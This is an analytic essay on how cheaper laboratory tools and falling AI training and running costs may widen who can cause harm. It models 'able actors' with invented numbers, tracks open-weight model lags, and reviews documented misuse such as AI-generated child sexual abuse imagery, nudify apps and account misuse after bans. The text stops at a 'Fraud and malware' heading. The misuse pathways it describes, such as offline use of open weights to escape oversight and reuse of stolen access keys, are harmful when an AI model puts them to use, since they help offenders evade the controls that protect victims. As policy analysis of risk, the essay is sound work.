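# Lowered barriers to entry in chemistry and machine learning: how cheaper, smaller tools change who can cause harm

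## What the barriers are and how to count who can pass them

A barrier to entry is a requirement a person must meet to make something: money, equipment, materials, written knowledge, practical skill, or enough secrecy to finish the job. These barriers long kept chemical weapons mostly in the hands of states, and the cost of building capable AI models still limits the best ones to a few companies. But laboratory equipment is getting smaller and more automated, and a given level of AI performance costs less each year. Officials and researchers worry that these changes will let more people cause serious harm. They disagree about how many more, and their disagreement is hard to follow without considering each barrier separately and asking whom it stopped.

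In October 2026, Cassandra Simmons-Brown, the acting US Deputy Assistant Secretary of War for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear defence, told a London conference on destroying chemical weapons that the integration of AI, automated chemistry, additive manufacturing (3D printing) and delivery by drone "is rapidly lowering traditional barriers to chemical weapon acquisition and use". The Ministry of Defence's *International experts convene in London to tackle evolving chemical weapons threats*, the British government's account of the event, reports her remark in a single sentence, without figures or examples. Her term for AI was "super intelligent systems", but she most likely meant AI in general rather than machines more intelligent than any human. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, President Trump had signed an order on 29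 September telling federal agencies to use the new name for the same technologies in official communications.

British officials were more guarded a month later. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, delivered to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (the body that oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention), the delegation said only that the rapid development of AI "may also alter proliferation risks". It called Russia the gravest threat to the Convention. That is a different problem, because a state that can already make nerve agents has passed every barrier that cheaper tools might lower.

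The claim about barriers is also older than the current generation of AI. In the summary of *Small Groups, Big Weapons*, a report for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, Hummel and Burpo (2020) wrote that commercial technology was reducing the financial, intellectual and material barriers to weapons of mass destruction. They added that the use of these technologies in such weapons was not inevitable and still met significant obstacles. Both statements can be true, because even a large drop in one barrier lets few new people through if another still stops them.

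### What stands in the way

According to NTI's *How Chemical Weapons Work*, a state chemical weapons programme needs specialised laboratory equipment, facilities, maintenance, storage and precursors. Precursors are chemicals used to make other chemicals, and governments regulate some of them. The programme then has to make a small batch successfully before it can scale up. A person planning a single poisoning needs far less of all this, so the barriers have to be stated for a particular act.

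Much of the equipment and expertise on that list is also used in ordinary research and industry. Tools and findings that can serve both legitimate and harmful ends are called dual use, and controls on them also burden legitimate users. Margaret Kosal of the Georgia Institute of Technology gave an example in the National Academies' *Reflections on the Democratization of Emerging Technologies at Scale* (2020), the record of a workshop talk. After attackers in Mosul added chlorine to vehicle bombs in late 2006 and 2007, the Iraqi government restricted chlorine, whose main use was to make drinking water safe. Shrapnel had caused most of the bombs' casualties, but the restriction, by her account, led to many deaths from cholera.

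Written knowledge is easy to share, but tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing, is hard to pass on in writing. When somebody at Kosal's talk asked whether people could now pick it up from YouTube or Google, she cited research by Kathleen Vogel of the University of Maryland and replied that complex science is still difficult even with YouTube. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, think that general-purpose AI can supply some kinds of tacit knowledge, because a user can describe a failed procedure and get tailored advice. They also report that some experts still see equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures as serious obstacles for novices.

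The need for secrecy is also a barrier, because a project that needs many people has many who might talk, and every purchase may leave a trace. Hummel and Burpo argue that larger terrorist networks are easier for the authorities to infiltrate, and that new technology may shrink the network a plot needs, possibly to one person. In *Small-Scale Chemical and Biological Production*, a paper from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, Dan Kaszeta argues that small-scale production takes so little money, space and labour that it can be easy to conceal, and that automation and microfluidics (chemistry in very narrow channels) make covert work easier than it was. *WMD in the Digital Age*, from the WMD Center at the US National Defense University (NDU), also lists a lower risk of detection among the effects of emerging technology. Automation helps with concealment when the machine is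 in a private building, because it replaces a possible witness, but renting time on somebody else's machine involves an operator who may look at the order.

Machine learning has different barriers, which follow from how developers build a model. A modern AI model is a large network of connected processing units, and the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Developers train the network by showing it many examples and adjusting the weights until its outputs improve. According to Bengio and colleagues, the main stage of training a leading general-purpose model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The usual measure of this work is compute, the number of computing operations a model needs, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Running the finished model, for example to answer a user's question, is called inference. It uses the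 weights the model already has and takes much less compute each time. Between training and inference, a developer can fine-tune an existing model by training it a little further on a narrower set of data for a particular purpose.

What a user can do with a trained model depends on how the developer releases it. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on its own computers, users send in requests, and the developer can refuse a request or close an account. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and alter them without paying for the original training. In discussing cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues point out that an attacker with a capable open-weight model can work entirely offline, without oversight.

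Developers can copy some of the ability of even a closed model through distillation, which means training a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot advance the frontier, because the student needs a better model to learn from, but it lets developers with modest budgets stay closer to it.

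Each new maker of a chemical needs their own materials and equipment, has to do the work by hand or have a machine do it, and must find more material for the next batch. By contrast, a new user of a published model needs a copy of it, which costs almost nothing to make. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the training barrier falls for everyone at once, and nobody can recall the copies.

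### The argument in four premises

People who argue that cheaper tools will lead to more harm by newcomers usually leave several steps unstated. The full argument has four premises.

1. Tools are getting cheaper, smaller and easier to use.
2. What these tools replace was the barrier that kept people out.
3. Some of the people who become able to do harm want to do it, and would choose this means.
4. Existing controls would miss them.

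Premise 1 is the easiest to support, and most of the evidence people offer for the whole argument supports only this premise. Kosal's example was "frugal science", research that designs for low cost and has produced paper-based diagnostic devices for poor countries. She supported it but warned that barriers to proliferation also fall when technical tasks become inexpensive. Kaszeta's examples of microfluidics and automation support this premise too. In machine learning, the falling cost of a given level of performance lowers barriers, although it also lets the richest developers buy more performance for the same money.

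Premise 2 is the easiest part of the chemistry argument to dispute. Suppose a machine now does in an afternoon what used to take a trained chemist a week. That is a large change if would-be attackers had been failing because they lacked a trained chemist, but it changes nothing if they had been failing because no supplier would sell them a precursor. A price series or a demonstration video cannot settle which is true, because both describe the tool, and the premise is about the people who do not yet have what they need. The premise looks easier to defend for software. A person who wanted a capable language model to write fraudulent messages, and could not afford to train one, lacked exactly what open weights supply.

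Premise 3 contains two claims: that some of the newly able people have bad intentions, and that they would choose a chemical (or an AI system) over a knife, a gun or a truck. A person can be able and hostile but still prefer another weapon. *Past as Prologue*, an article on the risk of non-state groups in Europe adopting chemical and biological weapons, treats the choice as depending on factors including the weapon's advantage over alternatives, its complexity, and the group's ideology and organisation.

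Premise 4 concerns the people whose job is to notice. Controls designed to detect large purchases may miss small ones, so Kaszeta's observation that small-scale production needs only modest inputs bears on premise 4 as much as on premise 1. But controls also include police work, informants and suppliers who find an order odd, and none of these depend on quantity. Hummel and Burpo judged in 2020 that the capacity to combat proliferation and limit its effects was still greater than the new threat. Their judgement predates present AI systems and may be out of date, but it shows that someone can fully accept the first premise and still reject the conclusion.

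### Counting the able

An able actor here is a person or group that can pass every barrier to a given harmful act, whether or not they want to commit it. Premises 1 and 2 together amount to the claim that the number of able actors is rising. The following example uses invented numbers to show what determines the size of the rise.

Suppose that in a population of 10 million people, 10,000 have the skill that some harmful act requires, and 1,000 of those 10,000 can also get the materials. The only other thing they need is a piece of equipment. If that equipment becomes so cheap that everyone has it, the number of people able to commit the act rises by however many of the 1,000 didn't already have the equipment.

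| What happens to the equipment | Share of the 1,000 who have it | Able actors | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becomes universal | from 5% to 100% | from 50 to 1,000 | 20 |
| Becomes universal | from 90% to 100% | from 900 to 1,000 | about 1.1 |
| Becomes cheaper only | from 5% to 20% | from 50 to 200 | 4 |

The top two rows have the same technology and price, but the number of able actors rises twentyfold in one and by about a ninth in the other.

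To work out the effect of removing one barrier, let *B* be the number of people who pass all the others, and let *s* be the share of those people who already pass this one too. Before the change there are *s* × *B* able actors. Removing the barrier raises that number to *B*, which multiplies it by 1/*s*. If a tool only lowers the barrier, so that the share rises from *s* to *t*, the multiplier is *t*/*s*, which can be at most 1/*s*.

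The effect of making equipment universal depends on what share of the people who pass the other barriers already own it. Suppose 10,000 of the 10 million people own the equipment, including 900 of the 1,000 who pass the other barriers. Giving it to everyone would raise the number of able actors from 900 to 1,000, a factor of about 1.1. Using the share of owners in the whole population, one in a thousand, would wrongly give a factor of a thousand. People who own laboratory equipment also tend to have laboratory skills and an account with a chemical supplier, because all three cluster in the same jobs. The more they cluster, the less the number of able actors grows when any one of them becomes universal.

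Clustering has the opposite effect when several barriers fall at once. If 1,000 of the 10,000 skilled people can get the materials, 200 have the equipment and 50 have both, then making the equipment universal raises the number of able actors from 50 to 1,000, a factor of 20. Making only the materials universal raises it from 50 to 200, a factor of 4. Making both universal raises it from 50 to 10,000, a factor of 200, which is well above the 80 that comes from multiplying the two separate factors. The difference comes from the 8,850 skilled people who lacked both things and so would not become able through either change alone. This is the best case for taking Simmons-Brown's remark seriously, because she spoke of technologies in combination. To defend her claim, someone would need to show that the combination removes every barrier still holding people back. Drones, for example, may help a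 person use a weapon but don't help them get the precursors to make one.

The share *s* also depends on the act. *Past as Prologue* concludes that small groups with relevant expertise can already carry out crude, low-level chemical attacks, while weapons of gigantic effect are likely to stay out of reach in the short term. For a crude attack, *s* may already be high for most of the barriers, so better tools would add few able actors. For a more ambitious attack, *s* may be tiny for several barriers, so removing one could multiply the number of able actors by a large factor, but from a starting point near zero.

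This way of counting treats actors as individuals, so it misses groups whose members can pass the barriers only by pooling their skills and contacts. But recruiting people makes secrecy harder to keep, so a tool that lets one person do the work of three also adds capable actors by removing the need to trust two others.

The count also treats each barrier as something a person either passes or does not, but skill is rarely all-or-nothing. Researchers who test AI systems therefore measure uplift, which is how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a tool raises a novice's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The novice still wouldn't count as able, but if 10,000 novices tried, the expected number of successes would rise from 10 to 100. Bengio and colleagues describe an ongoing debate over whether AI mainly helps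 malicious people who already have expertise or mainly brings in people with little prior knowledge. The number of able actors can grow a great deal if novices gain most, but it hardly changes if experts do, though each expert may work faster.

Past failures and controlled trials can provide some evidence about *s* for a real barrier, where a survey is not feasible. If a group had money, premises and equipment and still could not produce what it wanted, something else was stopping it. Trials can compare people who are given a tool with people who are not. Neither source gives a precise number, but a rough estimate may be enough to tell a multiplier of 1.1 from one of 20.

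### From able actors to harm

Almost everyone who could make a poison is a working chemist with no wish to hurt anyone. Estimating the expected harm therefore requires multiplying the number of people able to cause it by the share who intend to, the share of those who would choose this method, and the share of those whom controls would miss.

Suppose that one able actor in 10,000 in the invented population wants to kill strangers. With 50 able actors, the expected number of such people is 0.005, and with 1,000 it is 0.1. Suppose also that one in five of them would choose a chemical, and that existing controls would miss half of those who did. The expected number of undetected attackers then rises from 0.0005 to 0.01, which is still a twentyfold increase, so premise 2 holds in full. But the most likely number of attackers in this population is zero, both before and after. Whether a change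 from 1 chance in 2,000 to 1 in 100 is alarming depends on how much damage one attacker could do, which the count of able actors does not measure.

That calculation assumed that violent intent is as rare among the newly able as among the people who were able before. It may be more common, since the original 50 might be long-standing employees of firms that know them well, while the 950 newcomers work alone. If one newcomer in 1,000 had violent intent, the expected number of hostile able actors would rise nearly two hundredfold, from 0.005 to about 0.96, even though removing the barrier multiplied able actors by only 20. But if the people with violent intent all lacked the skill, cheap equipment would not make any of them able, and the expected number would not rise.

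What people hear can also change their intent. Kosal suggested that some ideas become threats partly because officials advertise them as threats. She gave the example of biological weapons, which the United States had described as dangerous because they were easy to convert and use, and said that Al Qaeda took notice. If she is right, analysts can't assume that the share of people who intend harm stays constant as barriers fall, because public warnings about falling barriers could change it.

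The numbers are quite different where software alone is enough to do the harm. Suppose 2 million people have the hardware and know-how to run and alter a certain kind of AI model, but only 2,000 of them can get access to one. If a developer then publishes the weights of such a model, the number of able actors rises from 2,000 to 2 million. At the same rate of one in 10,000, the expected number with harmful intent rises from 0.2 to 200. The rate is also likely to be higher than for chemical attacks, since many more people are willing to commit fraud than to poison strangers. With numbers this large, at least one attacker is very likely, and the count of able actors is much closer to a forecast, at least of how many people will try.

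## The falling cost of training and running AI models

A person who wants a capable AI model can either train one or run a copy of someone else's. Both have become cheaper, so premise 1 holds for machine learning on almost any reading. But the two costs have fallen at very different rates. Cheaper training mostly helps firms and laboratories that already have some money and skill, while anyone with a suitable computer can run a published model.

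### One formula, two effects

In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy. In 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, start from this example and build a small model of what such price falls do to rich and poor developers. They write the performance *p* of a trained model as

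*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

where *i* is the number of dollars spent on training compute. The function *f*ₕ, hardware price performance, turns dollars into computing operations, and *f*ₐ, algorithmic efficiency, turns operations into performance. Performance here means something directly measurable, such as accuracy on a test set. A capability, such as solving coding problems, is harder to quantify and may appear abruptly while performance rises smoothly.

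Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubled about every two years from 2006 to 2021, and that better algorithms halved every nine months the number of operations needed to reach 93% accuracy on ImageNet between 2012 and 2022. Together, these improvements would cut the cost by a factor of about 3.6 a year (1.4 from the chips times 2.5 from the algorithms). This is close to the fall in the ImageNet prices, which was a factor of about 3.8 a year.

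Suppose that over some period these improvements let one dollar buy what *k* dollars bought before. The new performance at budget *i* is then the old performance at budget *k* × *i*. A level of performance that used to cost *c* dollars now costs *c*/*k*, so more people can afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A developer with an unchanged budget gets what *k* times as much money used to buy, which they call the performance effect. Both effects depend on the same *k*, so if an improvement that everyone shares brings newcomers up to the old frontier, it also moves the leaders past it, unless the leaders' performance cannot improve any further.

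Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) developed this idea in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, but for training data instead of money. They assumed that more data always improves performance, with eventually diminishing returns, and modelled greater efficiency in several ways. One was a constant multiplier like *k*, as if every developer's data had been multiplied by the same factor.

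Pilz and colleagues imagine three actors with fixed budgets: a large investor who pushes the frontier, a secondary company, and an individual. At first, none of them can train a model with some capability X. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches X first, then the company, then the individual. If, for illustration, their budgets are $100 million, $1 million and $10,000, and *k* grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, the company reaches X about five years after the large investor, and the individual about ten years after. By then, the large investor's $100 million buys what would have cost $1 trillion at the original prices.

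The value of that lead depends on how performance rises with spending. If performance rises with the logarithm of spending, multiplying two budgets by *k* adds the same amount to the performance each one buys, so the gap between them stays the same. If performance has a ceiling, everyone else catches up once the leaders reach it. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and nobody gains much from a better one today. Pilz and colleagues also describe practical ceilings, where measured performance still rises but users no longer benefit, as with a content filter that already catches most harmful phrases.

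Ceilings matter for misuse because harmful tasks can have them too. A fraudulent email only has to be good enough to fool its reader, and once a cheap model can write one, a defender's better model may not help much. Pilz and colleagues point out that well-funded defenders could still run more copies, or faster ones. Tucker and colleagues had similarly argued that greater data efficiency also gives more people defensive tools, so its net effect on misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more.

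### The price of a GPT-2

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has the longest price series of any single language model. Training it took 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, at $8 per chip per hour, or about $43,000. In January 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy announced that he had trained a model that beat GPT-2's combined score on 22 tests of language and reasoning (quoted in Willison, 2026). Training took 3.04 hours on a machine with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips and cost about $73. The cost had fallen by a factor of nearly 600 in seven years, or a factor of about 2.5 each year.

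Cheaper chip time explains only a small part of the fall in cost. The price of an hour on one chip fell from $8 to about $3, a factor of 2.7. The number of chip-hours fell from 5,376 to about 24, a factor of about 220, because the chips were faster and training took less computation. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy credits better hardware, software, algorithms and data, and he suspects that 2.5 times a year underestimates how fast the cost is falling.

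The next few weeks proved him right. The record table in Karpathy's *nanochat*, the public code behind the experiment, shows training time falling from 3.04 hours at the end of January to 2.02 hours on 4 March. At the same hourly price, that cut the cost to about $48, or closer to $15 on discounted spare cloud capacity. The largest reduction came from switching to a different training dataset. Anyone who downloads the code gets these gains, so the assumption that all actors share efficiency improvements is close to true in this part of the field.

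GPT-2 is far too weak to worry anybody now. Karpathy compares talking to the new version to talking to a kindergartener. The interesting question is how long the same trend would take to bring a modern training run within an individual's reach. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, reportedly cost up to $100 million to train. For a budget of $10,000 the cost has to fall by a factor of 10,000, and at 2.5 times a year that takes

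*t* = ln(10,000) / ln(2.5) ≈ 10 years.

The answer depends heavily on the rate. Pilz and colleagues give two other price comparisons. One is a company's claim to have matched GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, two years later for a tenth of the price.

| Basis for the rate | Fall in cost per year | Years from $100 million to $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips alone, doubling every two years | 1.4 times | 27 |
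| GPT-2, 2019 to 2026 | 2.5 times | 10 |
| GPT-3, 2020 to 2022 | 3.2 times | 8 |
| ImageNet classifier, 2017 to 2021 | 3.8 times | 7 |

Estimates of how quickly better algorithms reduce the computation needed differ even for image classification, a well-studied task. Pilz and colleagues cite Hernandez and Brown, who found that the operations needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier, fell by 97.7% between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 15 months. Erdil and Besiroglu extended the analysis to 2022 and found a halving every nine months. Over ten years, the slower rate would cut the operations needed by a factor of about 220, and the faster one by about 10,000. Pilz and colleagues found little analysis of other kinds of model.

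I would put even less weight on any of these rates for models the size of GPT-4.

Karpathy found that settings he had tuned on small models did not carry over to larger ones. His training run used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and training GPT-4 took roughly half a million times as much. Training at that scale requires skilled engineers to keep thousands of chips working together, and a $10,000 budget does not cover them.

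Meanwhile, the leading models keep improving, partly for reasons the formula leaves out. Pilz and colleagues' three actors have fixed budgets, but real leaders raise theirs. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million, and GPT-4's reported budget three years later was about twenty times larger. By June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the largest cloud companies had quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4's release. Leaders also keep some improvements to themselves. OpenAI published the architecture and training methods of GPT-2 but almost nothing about those of GPT-4, and several large firms design their own chips. An outsider's *k* may therefore grow more slowly than a leader's.

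Small specialised models are an exception to this. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 needed. That is about two and a half times the compute of Karpathy's run, and would cost under $200 at his prices. For a model of that size, compute has almost stopped being a barrier, and the remaining barriers are data and expertise.

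### Running somebody else's model

About a year after GPT-4 came out, a model that matched it on two measures could run on a home computer. In June 2024, Google published the 27 billion weights, or parameters, of Gemma 2 27B, which was small enough to run on one high-end gaming graphics card of the time. In figures collected in August 2025 by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, Gemma scored 36% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 31%. Gemma was also slightly ahead on LM Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers.

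Epoch AI found that a person with one Nvidia RTX 5090, a top gaming card that cost under $2,500, could typically run models as capable as the best available 6 to 12 months earlier. The average lag was 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond and 12.4 months on LM Arena.

Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be longer. One possible sign of this is that the lag was longest on LM Arena, the only one of Epoch AI's four measures that relies wholly on people's votes. But the small models were also gaining faster than the frontier on LM Arena, by 125 points a year against 80. The estimate is more than a year old, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a dated list of its work on the subject, had no newer one for home hardware by the end of October 2026.

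Distillation is one reason the lag is so short. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen that it had trained on the outputs of its much larger model, R1. The smaller model scored 62% on GPQA Diamond. Alibaba's own Qwen 2.5 of the same size had scored 47% four months earlier.

### Open does not mean it runs at home

Open weights are free to download, but a computer has to hold them in memory to run the model. Epoch AI assumes that users compress each parameter to about half a byte. At that size, an RTX 5090 with 32 gigabytes of memory can hold about 40 billion parameters and still have room for software and the text the model is processing.

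The leading open models of 2026 are far larger. The investor Tomasz Tunguz lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters and Thinking Machines' Inkling at 975 billion, both from July 2026. With the same compression, Kimi K3's weights would take up about 1,500 gigabytes. Holding them would require 48 gaming cards, which would cost up to $120,000, not including anything needed to connect them. Inkling's weights would require 17 cards.

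Renting hardware is much cheaper than buying it. A machine with eight H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of memory, enough for Inkling's compressed weights, and costs about $24 an hour at the price Karpathy used. Kimi K3 would need three such machines. Many people can afford to rent these machines for a few hours, so size alone does not prevent individuals from running the best open models. But someone who wants complete privacy has to buy the hardware or settle for a smaller model.

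Smaller models also keep improving. Alibaba previewed a 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen 3.8 in July 2026, and by November Willison was writing about what a 27-billion-parameter version could do on his laptop.

### How far behind the best open models are

Published estimates of the lag for open models of any size range from about three to ten months. They vary mostly because researchers measure different things and differ in how strictly they define catching up.

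Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026 on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. In October 2025, it had estimated an average lag of three months since January 2023. Epoch's test is generous to open models because it counts one as having caught up once the older closed model is no longer significantly better. When Epoch required the open model to score higher, the estimated lag was six months.

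The four-month figure can also be checked against the gap in points. Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points on the index, and its trend analysis shows the frontier advancing by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the frontier takes about seven months to advance 8 points.

Other estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones vary. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the frontier. Using a different index, yaroslavvb (2026) found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model released only 3.4 months earlier. CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, though still behind the US frontier.

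The most useful comparison of open and closed models separates public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can train on, from private ones. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong forum post by the team behind the WeirdML benchmark, measured the lag using 17 benchmarks and about 110 data points. For each score threshold, it measured the time between the first closed model crossing it and the first open model doing so. OpenAI's o1-preview, for instance, crossed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek's R1 crossed 4.3 months later. By 2026 the lag was 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, and it had been growing since R1's release in January 2025.

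| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 on a composite index | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models on the Capabilities Index | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Photographs of furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on a suite of benchmarks | about 8 months |
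| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The private figure could be too high, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse than the originals. The LessWrong team still suspect that the gap on real tasks is larger than any benchmark shows, because the big closed developers have more customers and more varied data to learn from. Epoch AI adds that closed developers do not always release their best models, so outsiders cannot measure the full gap. Six to ten months seems a better guess than four, and Epoch AI's October figure for cyber skills, six to seven months, is at the low end of that range.

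### What could slow the fall in running costs

The price per token (a word or part of a word) for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. That is more than threefold a year, though the drop varied by task.

Reasoning models write out long chains of working before they answer, and Epoch AI found that the average length of their outputs was growing fivefold a year. Someone who always uses the newest reasoning model could therefore pay more per answer each year even as the price per token falls. Long outputs also take up memory. With answers of 20,000 tokens, an RTX 5090 has room for a model of only about 25 billion parameters instead of 40 billion.

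Prices could also stop falling for a while. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the supply of computing power to produce them. A shortage would raise the cost of renting chips to train or run models, but it would not affect someone who already owns a gaming graphics card and has downloaded a model.

### Which route does the spreading

For general-purpose models, the barrier has fallen mainly because people can copy models that others have trained. If training costs fall at the rate they did for GPT-2, a person with $10,000 could train something like GPT-4 in about 2033, ten years after its release. With a gaming card, the same person could run a comparable model in 2024. Even at the faster rate measured for ImageNet, they could run a copied model about six years before they could train one, and copying takes much less skill.

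Cheaper training matters because copying depends on somebody with money training a model and choosing to publish it. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, close to the 150 of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released less than six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and GPT-5 about eleven times as much, though it marks the GPT-5 figure as speculative. If these estimates are roughly right, a later developer can come close to a recent frontier model with a fraction of the compute, which also makes training compute a poor guide to what a model can do.

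At Karpathy's price per operation, Kimi's final training run would cost about $11 million, excluding staff, data and failed experiments. Many companies and governments could afford that, but hardly any individuals could. If the cost fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, it would take seven or eight years to reach $10,000. So the access effect mainly increases the number of organisations able to publish a strong model, and each model they publish becomes available to everyone at once.

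Access to AI capabilities spreads less smoothly than prices fall. The number of people with access to a given capability may hardly change for months and then jump on the day somebody posts a model's weights. If every developer stopped publishing weights tomorrow, new capabilities would spread only as fast as training costs fell, but the models already released would remain available. Once an open model is good enough to cause a particular harm, how long open models lag behind the most advanced ones matters less for that harm.

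## Harm already done with cheap AI systems

Open image models reached that point several years ago, so machine learning provides a better test than chemistry of premise 3, the claim that some people who gain the ability to do harm want to do it and would choose this means. People have already used AI to make sexual images of children and to extort money, and armies now want drones with computer vision. In each case, it matters whether the users are new and whether cost or lack of skill had kept them out.

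### Who can cut off the user

In this section, a harmful AI system is a model that someone adapts or runs for a harmful purpose. Using a company's hosted service to commit a crime is different, because the company can cut the user off.

A developer who publishes a model's weights can no longer refuse users, detect misuse, or repair safeguards as people find flaws in them, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

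Offenders who trade child sexual abuse images still prefer open models that run offline. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds these images online and gets them removed, monitors the forums where people trade them. In *Harm without limits* (2026), IWF analysts describe forum members warning each other that they could be traced if they use cloud services, and some forums ban anyone who tries.

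A company's ban applies to an account, so a banned person can return by using somebody else's. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes extortionists who stole a victim's access keys to AI services. They used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Some hosted services are built for a harmful purpose. "Nudify" apps, for example, turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude. Their users depend on an operator, as Claude's users do, but this operator does not want to turn them away. These apps take no more skill to use than any other phone app, so they matter as much as published weights when estimating how many people can cause harm. They are easier to shut down than published weights because they are run by a business that can be found.

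How much is known about misuse also depends on whether a system is hosted or local. Companies that host models keep records of what their customers do, so most of the detailed evidence on malware comes from hosted models. Nobody keeps such records for a downloaded model, so its misuse becomes visible only when the results turn up online or the police seize a computer.

### Sexual images of real people

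Fake sexual images are older than generative AI. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) traces the misuse back to face-swapping tools and describes a major change in 2021 and 2022, when developers released open-source diffusion models, which generate pictures from written descriptions. After that, people without technical expertise could misuse the technology too. The Internet Watch Foundation now judges that production has shifted from technical specialists to ordinary users, because adapting a model takes so little skill, time and money.

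Many of the people caught have been very young. In South Korea in 2024, according to the IWF, Telegram networks circulated thousands of fake sexual images of victims from more than 200 schools and universities and from the military. More than 80% of those arrested were teenagers. In Spain in 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims of nudify apps, and 11 boys had helped to make or spread the images. One pupil at a Romanian high school made fake nudes of 11 classmates.

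Few schoolchildren could have faked a convincing photograph by hand, so lack of skill was very probably the barrier for them. Arrest figures may overstate schoolchildren's share of offenders, since a boy who sends images around his own school is easier to catch than an adult who keeps everything offline.

Easy-to-use tools can also raise the share of people who intend harm, as well as the number who are able to cause it. A teenager may make a humiliating picture of a classmate if it takes a minute, even if they would never have spent weeks learning to edit photographs to do it, because a passing impulse is enough for an act this easy.

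The main statistics on AI-generated child sexual abuse material count images and videos, not the people who make them. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) gives a total of 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos for 2025, up 14% on the year before. Videos rose from 13 to 3,443, which implies that still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600. IWF then found 6,310 images in the first half of 2026 alone (Pandey, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, 2026). The number of people able to make these images can hardly have dropped by a third and then recovered, so the counts must partly reflect where analysts looked and what offenders preferred to make.

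The 265-fold rise in videos has the same weakness, because a few makers with better software could account for much of it. Euronews (2026), reporting on IWF's findings, says that anyone can now make simple material, but a few skilled creators produce the longer work. IWF's analysts also saw advertisements for courses in making realistic images, which suggests that the skill still has value.

AI-generated child sexual abuse material is still a small part of what the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) handles. IWF received 491 reports containing realistic AI material in 2025, up from 193 in 2024, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) puts all of IWF's confirmed reports that year at 312,030, so about one in 640 involved AI. IWF believes much more exists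 on private devices and encrypted networks that its analysts can't search.

Children's own reports don't depend on where analysts search. British under-18s can ask IWF to get sexual images of themselves taken down, and since 2025 they have been able to mark an image as fake. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* gives 397 reports marked this way for 2025 and 420 for the first half of 2026. The figures include ordinary photo editing, and the option was new in 2025, so they probably overstate the growth. They are still more consistent with the school cases than with misuse by a few specialists.

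### Fraud and malware

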